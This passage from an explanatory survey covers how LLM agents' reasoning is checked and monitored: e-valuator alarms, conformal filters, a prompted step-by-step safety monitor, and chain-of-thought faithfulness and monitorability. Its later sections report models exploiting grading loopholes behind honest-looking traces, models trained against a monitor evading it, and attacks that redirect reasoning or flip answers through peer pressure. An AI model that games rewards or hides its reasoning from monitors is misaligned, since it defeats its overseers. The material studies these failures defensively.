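These results assume that the labels are right. If people mislabel 1% of the traces at random, a sample of 1,850 contains about 18 wrong labels, and h\* disagrees with all of them. A learner that accepts only checkers with no errors on the sample would discard h\* and might find no checker. The γ-TVPAC learner is even more fragile, because a single faulty trace among the supposedly correct solutions makes it discard h\* and lose the guarantee against false acceptances.

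In an appendix, Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption that H contains a perfect checker, a setting called agnostic learning. The learner returns the checker with the fewest errors on the sample, and the guarantee is that its error rate exceeds that of the best checker in H by at most ε. If the best one errs on 8% of traces, the returned checker may err on up to 9% at ε = 0.01. The number of traces needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For a million checkers and ε = δ = 0.01, the constants in the proof give about 383,000 traces, roughly 200 times as many as before. They also prove a similar result for TVPAC.

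The agnostic version of SVPAC tolerates wrong labels, but it measures a checker's errors against the labels rather than the truth. If the people who label the traces regularly miss mix-ups between purchase and delivery dates, a checker that misses them too gets a good score.

Even TVPAC assumes that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. If the shop starts selling groceries, a checker trained on returned coats has no proven error rate for spoiled milk. If h\* also judges groceries correctly, the γ-TVPAC learner would still accept no faulty trace, but it might reject nearly every valid grocery refund.

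## An alarm with a known error rate built on any monitor's scores

Many developers already have a checker that scores each step and don't want to train a new one on labelled traces. They need a rule for when the scores are bad enough to stop the agent, and they need to know how often that rule will stop a good run.

The scores usually come from one of two kinds of model. A process reward model is a language model fine-tuned to distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones. After each step, it outputs a number between 0 and 1, which developers read as the probability that the step is correct or that the run will succeed. A judge model is an ordinary language model prompted to output such a number. Both models' scores are estimates with no guarantee of accuracy.

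*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns a monitor's scores into an alarm with a limited false-alarm rate. The method uses only the scores and a set of past runs with known outcomes, so it also works with monitors whose inner workings are secret.

### Why a simple threshold gives no guarantee

Suppose the shop stops its agent whenever the score falls to 0.01 or below, hoping to stop at most 1% of good runs. This rule can stop far more than 1% of them even if the scores are calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of runs with a score of 0.3 succeed.

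Sadhuka and colleagues give an example with two possible scores. Of 100,000 runs, 99,000 get a score of 0.005, and 495 of these succeed. The other 1,000 get a score of 0.5, and 500 of these succeed. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the threshold stops 495 of the 995 successful runs, or about half. This can happen because calibration describes the success rate at each score, while the false-alarm rate depends on how the scores are distributed among successful runs.

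Testing after every step makes the problem worse, because one unlucky score is enough to trigger the alarm on a good run. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, prove a bound for releasing an answer too early, and the same calculation applies to false alarms. If each step has a probability of at least c of producing a misleading score, whatever came before, then the probability of getting one or more misleading scores within T steps is at least 1 − e^(−cT). For c = 0.05, the bound is 39% after ten steps and 92% after fifty.

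### A bet against success

Sadhuka and colleagues treat the alarm as a test of the hypothesis that the run will end with a correct answer. The alarm sounds when the scores give strong enough evidence against that hypothesis. A false alarm therefore stops a run that would have succeeded.

Let p₁ be the probability distribution of score sequences in successful runs, and p₀ the distribution in unsuccessful ones. After step t, with scores S₁, ..., Sₜ, the evidence is the density ratio

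Mₜ = p₀(S₁, ..., Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, ..., Sₜ).

A ratio of 10 means that these scores are ten times as likely in an unsuccessful run as in a successful one.

Suppose each score is either low or high, independently of the others. In successful runs 20% of scores are low, and in unsuccessful runs 60% are. Each low score multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the ratio starts at 1, the scores low, high, low, low, low change it to 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and then 40.5.

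In a successful run, the ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. At each step it triples with probability 0.2 and halves with probability 0.8, so its expected value after the next step equals its present value (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1). Statisticians call such a process a martingale. An e-process is slightly more general. It is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, never exceeds the value of a fair game that starts at 1.

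Under Ville's inequality, published in 1939, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro and stops on reaching 20. In a fair game, the expected amount stays at 1 euro. If the gambler reaches 20 euros with probability q, those cases contribute 20q to the expected amount, and the other cases can't contribute less than zero. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%.

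If the shop sounds the alarm when the ratio reaches 20, it will therefore stop at most 5% of good runs, no matter how long they last or how often it checks. In the example, the alarm sounds at the fifth step.

Other e-processes give the same protection, but in unsuccessful runs the logarithm of the density ratio grows at least as fast on average as that of any other e-process. In the example, the logarithm grows by about 0.38 per step, so the ratio typically takes about eight steps to reach 20 in an unsuccessful run.

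### Estimating the ratio

Real scores depend on one another, and nobody knows p₀ and p₁. Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier, a simple model that predicts from the first t scores whether the run will succeed. If it predicts success with probability g, and a share π of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

Mₜ ≈ (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

Suppose 57% of runs succeed, and after the third step the classifier gives a run a 20% chance of succeeding. The estimated ratio is then 0.8/0.2 × 0.57/0.43, or about 5.3.

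e-valuator trains one such classifier for each step number, by logistic regression, a standard statistical method that runs on a laptop. But an estimated ratio is not exactly a fair game, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees that a threshold of 1/α is safe. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take the threshold from past runs.

### A threshold from successful runs

The past runs with known outcomes form the calibration set. e-valuator trains the classifiers on half of it and sets the threshold with the other half, using only the successful runs. It computes Mₜ at every step of these n runs and records the maximum for each run. It then sorts the maxima and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold c, where k is the smallest number with

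Pr[Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k] ≤ δ.

Here Bin(n, 1 − α) is the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability 1 − α.

According to Proposition 1, the resulting false-alarm rate is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs. The proof has three steps:

1. The alarm sounds during a run exactly when the run's maximum exceeds c. The number of checks therefore doesn't matter, and it is enough to study the maxima.
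2. Let q be the smallest value that the maximum stays at or below in a share of at least 1 − α of successful runs. If c ≥ q, the false-alarm rate is at most α.
3. The threshold c lies below q only if at least k of the n calibration maxima do. Each maximum lies below q with probability at most 1 − α, and the runs are independent. So the probability that c is too low is at most Pr[Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k], which is at most δ by the choice of k.

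The proof holds for any statistic computed from the scores so far, not only for density-ratio estimates like Mₜ. The bound on false alarms therefore holds even if the classifier is badly trained, though such a classifier may miss failures.

The alarm threshold needs to be calibrated on whole runs. In tests, *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance, missed its false-alarm target when its threshold was calibrated on separate time windows. It met the target after calibration on complete machine histories.

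### How many successful runs it takes

The most cautious threshold available is the largest of the n maxima (k = n). It is too low with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ, which must not exceed δ. A false-alarm rate of 10% with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 29 successful runs, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. At the same confidence, a rate of 5% requires 59 runs and 1% requires 299. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), statisticians knew such minimum sample sizes before anyone monitored language models.

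With fewer runs, the algorithm sets the threshold to infinity, so the alarm never sounds. The guarantee on false alarms still holds, but the monitor is useless, and an operator who didn't check the threshold might conclude from the silence that nothing is wrong.

If its agent succeeds 57% of the time, the shop needs about 102 labelled runs to get 29 usable ones, because half of the calibration set goes to the classifiers and unsuccessful runs don't count.

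More runs allow a lower threshold, which catches more failures. With 29 runs, the threshold is the largest of their maximum scores, and the alarm stops only about 3% of good runs on average, although the shop was willing to accept 10%. With 100 runs, the threshold is the fifth-largest maximum, and the average rises to about 5%.

An alarm can also stay silent even when there are plenty of calibration runs. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a system that warns of agent failures, sorts partial traces into a few levels of risk. At a false-alarm target of 10%, 25 of its 48 trained monitors raised no alert on any test run. Successful calibration runs had reached the highest risk level so often that even an alarm set to that level would have exceeded the target.

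### Tests on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator with three agents: Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasons step by step. The table also gives the AUC of the scores, which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than an unsuccessful one (0.5 for guessing).

| Dataset | Agent | Source of the scores | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
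| MedQA (medical questions) | OctoTools | Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 0.700 |
| MATH (competition problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | process reward model | 0.692 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 0.654 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | Claude Sonnet 4 | process reward model | 0.624 |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | Aviary | Claude Haiku 3.5 as judge | 0.602 |
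| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | Claude Sonnet 4 | process reward model | 0.592 |

None of these scores separates good runs from bad ones very well, so they are a fair test of a method that is supposed to work with any checker.

There were four other alarms for comparison. Two stop a run when its score falls below α, using either the raw scores or scores recalibrated on past runs. The third, called the PAC verifier, applies the threshold procedure of Proposition 1 to the raw scores, without a density ratio. The fourth, randomized Ville, uses the estimated density ratio with a threshold of 1/α, which it lowers at random at the last step. For HotpotQA and a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%, Sadhuka and colleagues report these results:

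| Alarm | Good runs stopped | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Randomized Ville | 41% | 84% |
| e-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| PAC verifier | 12% | 36% |

On all six datasets, e-valuator stayed within the permitted rate and caught at least as many bad runs as any other method that stayed within it. But few operators would accept losing 40% of their good runs, and every method catches fewer bad runs at stricter limits.

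Stopping bad runs early also saves tokens. Sadhuka and colleagues report keeping up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy with 80% of the tokens on one unnamed dataset. On MATH, e-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the original accuracy, which fell from 57% to 49%. This gain is modest, since skipping a random 16% of the questions would also save about 16% of the tokens and keep about 84% of the correct answers. But the alternatives needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

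### Whether the density ratio is worth the trouble

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared e-valuator with a simpler alarm that sounds when any raw score falls below one fixed threshold. They set this threshold in two ways. One controls the false-alarm rate with high probability, as Proposition 1 does. The other controls it only on average over possible calibration sets, and chooses the strictest threshold λ with

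n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where R(λ) is the share of successful calibration runs that λ would stop and ε is the permitted rate.

Controlling the false-alarm rate only on average takes less data. For a rate of 10%, nine successful runs are enough, whereas Proposition 1 needs 29. But with nine runs, the rule sets the threshold at the lowest score in any of them, and there is a 39% chance (0.9⁹) that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10%. An operator who calibrates once and then relies on the alarm for a year has good reason to prefer the stronger guarantee of Proposition 1.

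On MATH, the fixed threshold with high-probability control caught about as many wrong solutions as the corresponding version of e-valuator, and it raised the alarm earlier, about halfway through the solution. This conflicts with the poor results of the PAC verifier, which works almost the same way. Schirmer and colleagues used a different process reward model and other generators. They also averaged the delay only over the bad runs each alarm caught, so an alarm that also catches the harder, later failures looks slower. A density ratio should help most when the scores mean different things at different steps, which a fixed threshold doesn't account for. The two papers don't show how common that is.

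A second version of e-valuator in their comparison, e-valuator-anytime, exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate at 5% and 10% for the small model Mistral-7B.

The quality of the scores mattered more than the choice of alarm. At a permitted rate of about 30%, alarms based on a process reward model caught more than 90% of Mistral's wrong solutions. Alarms based on the generator's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about 50%.

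In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a better signal from rules a person can read, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action. A search program combines the rules so that they fire often in bad runs and rarely in good ones, and a betting statistic adds up the evidence. On 120 programming tasks, the alarm stopped 29 of 98 bad runs and 3 of 22 good ones, and saved 34% of the tokens. With only 22 good runs, the actual false-alarm rate could be between about 3% and 35%.

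### What the false-alarm rate leaves open

Like the soundness error of a Self-Proving model's checker, the false-alarm rate doesn't show what share of the verdicts are wrong. If the shop's agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs, and the alarm stops 10% of the good runs and half of the bad ones, 90 of its 140 alarms are false. If the agent succeeded more often and the alarm's rates stayed the same, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

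Proposition 1 also sets no limit on missed failures. If the scores carry no information, the alarm still stays within its false-alarm limit, but it stops bad runs at the same low rate as good ones. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user who cares more about missed failures can swap the two hypotheses. The shop would then calibrate on unsuccessful runs and accept a run only when its scores give enough evidence of success. With a weak checker, the shop would then reject many good runs instead of letting bad ones through.

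Cho and Sun take this second approach for systems that revise an answer until it seems good enough to release. They collect wrong answers that received high scores and rank each new answer's score among theirs. An e-process accumulates these ranks over successive attempts, and the system releases an answer when the e-process reaches 1/α. The proof assumes that the collected failures are at least as deceptive as the ones the system will meet, but not that new tasks resemble old ones. The bound covers only tasks that the system can't reliably solve, so it doesn't count wrong answers released too early on solvable tasks.

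E-valuator labels each run only by its final answer. An argument with an invalid step but a correct answer therefore counts as a good run, and the guarantee limits how often the alarm may stop such runs. An alarm after step 5 also doesn't locate the mistake, since step 5 may only have added the last bit of evidence needed to trigger it. If the shop labels every run that ends with a satisfied customer as successful, a refund that satisfies the customer counts as a success even without an identity check. The shop could instead label runs by whether they follow the identity-check rule, but a temporal-logic monitor already enforces that rule without statistical error.

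Finally, the false alarm rate is an average over all good runs, so an alarm can stay within its limit and still raise far more false alarms for one group of customers than for the rest. This could happen with the identity monitor that misreads names in an unfamiliar script.

### Removing claims instead of stopping the run

A filter can also remove the doubtful parts of an answer and keep the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, do this with conformal prediction, a family of methods that set thresholds from past examples, much as e-valuator does. They split an answer into claims, score each claim by comparing it with other answers to the same question, and remove every claim that scores below a threshold. They set the threshold so that all remaining claims are true in, for example, 90% of answers. This limits the share of answers that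 still contain a false claim, whereas e-valuator limits the share of good runs that it stops.

Removing one claim from an argument can leave another without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that computes the slope of a line in two ways, sets the results equal and solves for an unknown. The older filter removes the wrong claims at the end, but it also removes the second slope, so the next line sets the first slope equal to an expression that the solution never introduced.

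Rubin-Toles and colleagues have GPT-4o draw a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it depends on. The filter drops every claim above a risk threshold, then any claim that depends on a dropped one. Lowering the threshold can only remove claims. For each calibration example, people determine where the first unsound argument appears as the threshold rises, and the filter takes its threshold from the sorted results. With n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the probability that every remaining claim follows from the question, accepted facts and the claims before it is at least 1 − α. If the graphs are accurate and every original answer contains an error, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter removes little more than the guarantee requires.

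On MATH, the filter reached 90% on this measure and kept close to 80% of the claims. At that level, only 64% of the error-free outputs still contained a correct final answer. An empty output also counts as error-free, so the guarantee doesn't ensure a useful output. The shortened arguments did help GPT when it used them as a starting point. With a target of 95%, its error rate fell from 28% to 10% when it completed them, but only to 26% when it completed arguments from the older filter.

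The lower bound holds even if the graphs are wrong, but it uses the labellers' interpretation of "follows from". GPT-4o also had difficulty drawing graphs for long arguments, where a filter would be most useful.

This filter works only on finished answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, apply the threshold during generation and stop when the argument's risk score crosses it. The score must never fall as the argument grows, or an argument over the threshold could drop back under it. They ensure this by adding a fixed penalty for every claim. The required size of the penalty depends on all possible arguments, which nobody can examine, so in practice they choose it from calibration examples. They can also calibrate for the opposite goal of including every true claim, but the output then includes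 some false ones.

### When new runs differ from the calibration runs

The guarantees of e-valuator and the conformal filters hold only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists reasons this assumption is hard to justify in practice: prompts arrive over time, users adapt to earlier replies, tools create feedback loops, and companies update their models.

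*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends the filter's guarantee to changes in the mix of questions. The extended guarantee holds only if the user specifies the possible changes in advance and the relation between a question and its outcome stays the same.

That relation can change even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies groups of agents that see one another's answers, where an attacker can use peer pressure to make a model abandon a correct answer. It tests an existing rule for deciding when to act on an answer and when to ask a human. The rule was calibrated without such pressure. When it pooled several models, it acted on the attacker's answer in 12% of the cases where pressure had changed the answer. For Qwen2.5-32B alone, it did so in 71% of them.

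Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Green SARC* (2026) describes a system that controls the cost of agents. A bound calibrated on short conversations held for 98.8% of long ones instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. Adjusting the bound as new results came in lowered the figure to 90.0%.

When outcomes are unknown, a monitor can instead adjust its threshold to keep the overall share of alarms constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) proves that the threshold then also adapts to slow failures, so they raise few extra alarms. If the scores get steadily worse by an amount c per step and the threshold adjusts with step size η, the alarm rate rises by only c/η. With c = 0.0002 and η = 0.02, the increase is one percentage point, and it stays at that level however bad the scores become. To the shop, a slowly failing agent would look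 almost the same as a harmless change in its customers' questions.

Telling the two apart requires new outcomes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) uses an e-process to compare a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, and raises an alarm when they no longer match. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm, even if the comparison runs indefinitely. The shop could label a small random sample of runs each week and recalibrate when this second alarm sounds. In Farran's tests, detection took much longer when the change affected only some of the inputs.

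## A language model prompted to judge each step

The judge models that e-valuator uses give each step only a numerical score. With a longer prompt, the same kind of model can also name the mistake and quote the sentence that contains it, without training or formal rules. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, the Reasoning Safety Monitor, in *Beyond Content Safety*.

They call a trace safe if every step fits the problem and the earlier steps, the trace is no longer than the problem warrants, and no text planted by an attacker has redirected it. They sort violations into nine types, shown here with examples from the shop.

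| Stage | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the problem | Misinterpretation | The customer wants to exchange a coat, and the agent prepares a refund |
| Reading the problem | Missing constraint | The agent plans a refund without the identity check |
| Reading the problem | Symbol mapping error | "60 euros off" becomes "60% off" |
| Reasoning | Logical fallacy | "Damaged goods qualify. This coat qualifies, so it is damaged." |
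| Reasoning | Calculation error | From 2 May to 5 June is 24 days |
| Reasoning | Inconsistency | The customer paid by card in step 2 and by PayPal in step 6 |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop | The agent keeps restating the return policy |
| Managing the process | Goal deviation | The agent starts comparing coat brands |
| Managing the process | Premature conclusion | The agent approves the return before looking up the purchase date |

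Human annotators labelled the errors in 4,111 traces, of which 1,000 came from ordinary mathematics problems and the rest from models under attack. In the ordinary traces, 34.6% of errors were logical fallacies and 25.2% were calculation errors. The three process errors together made up at most 1.7%. Under an attack designed to keep the model writing, 69.6% of errors were loops. Wang and colleagues conclude that a process error is a strong sign of an attack. This may hold for mathematics problems, but a shop agent in a long conversation could easily lose track of the request without being attacked.

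### The prompt and the interrupt signal

Like interwhen, the monitor treats a blank line as the end of a step. It then sends a language model the nine error types, the original problem and all the steps so far. The model returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the error type, a confidence between 0 and 1, a quotation of the faulty text and a short explanation.

Two instructions in the prompt limit false alarms. The model may flag only statements that the trace presents as conclusions, not guesses or questions such as "Maybe X is true", so a generator can try a hypothesis and drop it. The model must also judge only the newest step. If it misses a mistake at step 5, it doesn't check that step again, but it can still flag a later step that contradicts step 5 as an inconsistency.

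The generator keeps writing while the monitor reads. If the monitor's verdict is "unsafe" with confidence of at least τ, an interrupt signal stops the generator. A higher τ means fewer false alarms but more missed errors. Wang and colleagues designed the monitor for text and leave agents that use tools for future work. A shop that used the monitor unchanged would have to hold back tool calls that issue refunds until the monitor had read them, as interwhen does.

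Every call to the monitor includes all the earlier steps, so it reads far more text than the generator writes. For a trace of 40 steps with 50 tokens each, it reads 41,000 tokens of reasoning to check 2,000. The delay is small because the two models work at the same time. In one test the monitor added 4% to the running time, and in another it cut a loop that would have lasted 428 seconds to less than 4. It failed on a loop that contained no blank lines because it received the whole loop as a single step, and that run took 50 seconds instead of 42.

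### What the accuracy figures license

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 450 faulty traces with four judge models. They compared it with a process reward model and with SelfCheckGPT, which detects hallucinations by generating several answers and looking for disagreements between them.

| Checker | Located the first faulty step | Named the right error type, where the step was right |
|---|---|---|
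| SelfCheckGPT | 44.36% | – |
| Process reward model | 68.83% | – |
| GPT-4o | 73.11% | 70.00% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.66% | 75.33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.00% | 80.44% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 84.88% | 85.37% |

The second column counts only traces in which the monitor found the right step. The best monitor therefore got both the step and the type right in about 72% of traces (0.8488 × 0.8537).

With 450 traces, the 84.88% figure has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. This margin applies to new traces from the same mixture of sources, but that mixture is unclear. Wang and colleagues describe it as 50 traces from each of five sources, which would total 250 rather than 450.

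The mix of error types matters because some are much harder to find than others. In a revised version of the test, Gemini 3 Flash located 100% of the logical fallacies but only 42% of the missing constraints. Skipping the identity check, the error the shop cares about most, is a missing constraint, so the shop should expect this monitor to miss it more often than the average error.

The first version didn't test how often the monitor interrupts correct reasoning. In the revised version, Gemini 3 Flash flagged 2 of 193 correct traces, while the process reward model flagged 7. This is a good result for Gemini 3 Flash, but its true false-alarm rate could be nearly 4%, and the traces come from a mathematics benchmark.

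On other material, prompted judges can do much worse. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three OpenAI models vote on whether analyses of security flaws in computer code were correct, partially correct or incorrect. The judges had the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. When DeepSeek-14B generated the analyses, their verdict matched the human label in 42% of cases, while a judge that always answered "correct" would have matched 53%. Across three generators, they labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

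In one of these analyses, the generator claimed that hidden null characters would make a program measure a text as too short and then copy too much of it. The judges accepted the claim, although this can't happen because the measuring and copying functions stop at the same null character. When Li and colleagues required quotations from the code as evidence, the judges accepted almost nothing. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not hopeless. These judges rated whole analyses instead of single steps, so it would be unfair to compare their results directly with the 84.88%. Still, a shop can't assume that a monitor tested on mathematics will work on refunds.

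No theorem limits how far the monitor's accuracy can fall on a new kind of trace. Calibrating its confidence values, as e-valuator does with scores, would limit false alarms but not missed errors. A test on stored traces also can't predict the monitor's accuracy on a generator rewarded in training for passing it. Wang and colleagues describe attackers who adapt to the monitor as an open problem.

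### Properties that nobody has formalised

The best argument for using a judge model is that it can check requirements that no other checker can. For example, no temporal formula defines when an agent has drifted from the customer's request, because a program would first have to determine which thoughts are relevant to that request. A judge model can make a reasonable guess from the text.

The judge needs a prompt that lists the errors to look for. When Wang and colleagues included their list of nine error types, Gemini 3 Flash located 94% of the loops and 98% of the goal deviations, but without the list it located only 2% and 30%. Part of this difference may come from the labelling, since the annotators used the same list and the judge has to pick the exact step at which they thought a loop began.

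The monitor also worked in live tests. An attack that used misleading worked examples got DeepSeek-V3.2 to give the attacker's answer on 78% of questions without the monitor, and on none when GPT-4o monitored it. The monitor reduced a second attack's success rate from 30% to 3%. These figures count only wrong answers that reached the user, so they exclude runs that the monitor stopped, which left the user with no answer.

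The shop would do better to keep its one-bit monitor for the identity rule, since that monitor makes no such mistakes. But an imperfect judge is usually the only check available for drift.

### Why one trace can't show what influenced an answer

VeriCoT can accept a conclusion because it follows from true premises, regardless of how the model arrived at the text. A monitor that looks for bias, cheating or manipulation draws conclusions about why the model gave its answer, so it has to assume that the written reasoning, often called the chain of thought, reflects the computation behind the answer. Researchers call such reasoning faithful.

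To say that something influenced an answer is to say that the answer would have been different, or less likely, without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, turn this into a measurement. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the sentence "I'm a loyal customer" affects decisions on late returns. It runs the same request many times with and without the sentence. If p₁ is the approval rate with the sentence and p₀ the rate without it, the share of approvals that the sentence influenced is at least

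R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁.

With p₁ = 50% and p₀ = 30%, R is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. This assumes that approvals not influenced by the sentence are no more common when it is present. The true share of approvals influenced by the sentence can be higher, because it may also have influenced some that would have happened without it.

If the agent gives the sentence as a reason in only 10% of the approvals, then at least three quarters of the influenced approvals have traces that omit the influence. But a single trace is not enough to determine whether it omits an influence, because that depends on what the agent would have done without the sentence. The claim that a trace omits an influence is therefore a claim about several runs, like the hyperproperties of Clarkson and Schneider.

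Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that earlier failures came from easy tasks, on which a model can settle on its answer first and then write a justification. Traces might be more reliable on hard problems, where the model can't reach the answer without writing. Bürger and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B diagnose one of ten thyroid conditions from patient records. They counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. For each detail in a record, they compared traces from the full record (at least a thousand where needed) with traces from the same record without that detail.

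The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason. When Bürger and colleagues added each detail only after the model had settled on an answer, sex had about 7% of its full effect and the thyroxine entry about 14%. Most of the influence therefore came through the writing of the trace.

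These influences were harmless, and the models had at most 31 billion parameters. A model that named every detail as a reason would get a perfect score on this measure, because the experiment can't establish that a detail had no influence.

### OpenAI's monitorability tests

A reasoning trace can be useful to a monitor even if it doesn't fully describe the model's computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. Monitorability therefore depends on both the monitor and the agent, so a better monitor can make the same agent more monitorable.

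OpenAI created 13 evaluations with 24 test environments, of three types:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint to the answer. The monitor has to find evidence in the trace that the hint changed the model's behavior.
- Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
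- Outcome tests concern a property of the output that a program can measure, such as whether code cheats on its tests. The monitor has to predict this property from the trace.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains that the score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and passes 90% of negative cases scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

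Intervention tests need many runs. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer generated 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. The test uses one set of responses to select the prompts on which the intervention had an effect and a separate set to calculate the score. If the same responses were used for both, the selection would favor prompts on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

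OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better in almost every setting with the reasoning trace than with only the actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. A small model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger model that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax." Monitorability was very low on one test of whether models adopt a user's mistaken moral judgment to please the user.

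Asking the model afterwards whether it had used the hint also helped the monitor, mainly when the monitor could read the model's new reasoning as well as its reply. A model's report about its motives is therefore a poor substitute for its reasoning trace.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two large reinforcement-learning runs and found no material decline. It warned that two runs are little evidence and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

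Li and colleagues also warn that a test may not show whether the trace helps a monitor if the final answer alone reveals the property being tested. In one of their experiments, a monitor with access to traces correctly identified which answers had been changed by a hint from an authority, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did equally well. They suggest that every claim about monitoring should list the links it depends on, from computation to trace to verdict, and mark each as supported, unsupported or assumed. The claim should also name the text that the monitor read, because if a company releases only a summary of the trace, doubts and corrections that the monitor needs may be missing.

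### An upper limit from information theory

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much a trace can help even an ideal monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y the property of the output that the monitor should predict. The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If δ is the gain in an ideal monitor's accuracy from reading the trace, then

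0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

If the mutual information is 0.005 (with natural logarithms), δ is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the mutual information is zero, reading the trace doesn't help.

A trace can be closely tied to the output and still be useless for a particular question. The information it carries about the output divides into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

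Suppose the shop agent's output contains an amount and an account, and the monitor has to predict whether the account is wrong. If the trace discusses only the amount, it helps predict the output, so I(O; Z | X) is positive. But if the amount is unrelated to the choice of account, the trace doesn't help predict whether the account is wrong, so I(Y; Z | X) is zero. Monitoring therefore requires a trace that helps predict the output, but this is not sufficient.

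Real monitors are less accurate than the ideal one for two reasons. They may misjudge which output the trace will lead to, or they may fail to recognise the property in the output. Anwar and colleagues call the first problem the information gap (G) and the second elicitation error (E). The loss of accuracy is at most √(2(G + E)). If the generator's own model serves as the monitor, G is zero in theory, but E remains. Anwar and colleagues expect E to be the larger problem for current models.

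The theory covers properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats. It is unclear whether it also covers properties of the computation itself, such as whether a sentence from a loyal customer influenced a refund decision.

### When training weakens the link

Anwar and colleagues also trained models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks whose automatic grading had a loophole. In one, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, and any code that compiled earned the reward, even if it expressed something trivial. The monitor read the prompt and trace, then predicted whether the model was exploiting the loophole.

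On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the training gave no reward for deceiving it. The traces looked like honest attempts, but the outputs exploited the loophole. When the reward also depended on the monitor's approval, the monitor's accuracy fell further on all three tasks. On the third task, programming, the model exploited the loophole less at first. After about 400 training steps it resumed, and the monitor no longer detected it. An accuracy measured before such training would have greatly overstated the monitor's accuracy afterward.

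The damaged traces were still easy to read. On the programming task, a judge model gave traces from a model trained only on the task reward 4.0 out of 4 for legibility but 0.81 for completeness. The completeness rating can also mislead. On the mathematics task, traces from a model trained for the monitor's approval scored 3.27 for completeness, close to the 3.33 for traces from a training method that kept the monitor accurate.

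That method adds a reward for traces that make the output predictable. It estimates this reward by comparing each trace with others for the same prompt. The method kept the monitor's accuracy high and prevented or removed the exploitation on the programming and mathematics tasks, but only reduced it on the Lean task.

Anwar and colleagues used small models and deliberately flawed rewards, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with OpenAI's two stable training runs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also identifies badly specified rewards as a cause of lost monitorability. Developers can't easily rule out such flaws in a large training run with many kinds of tasks.

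### Looped models and GPT-6 Astra

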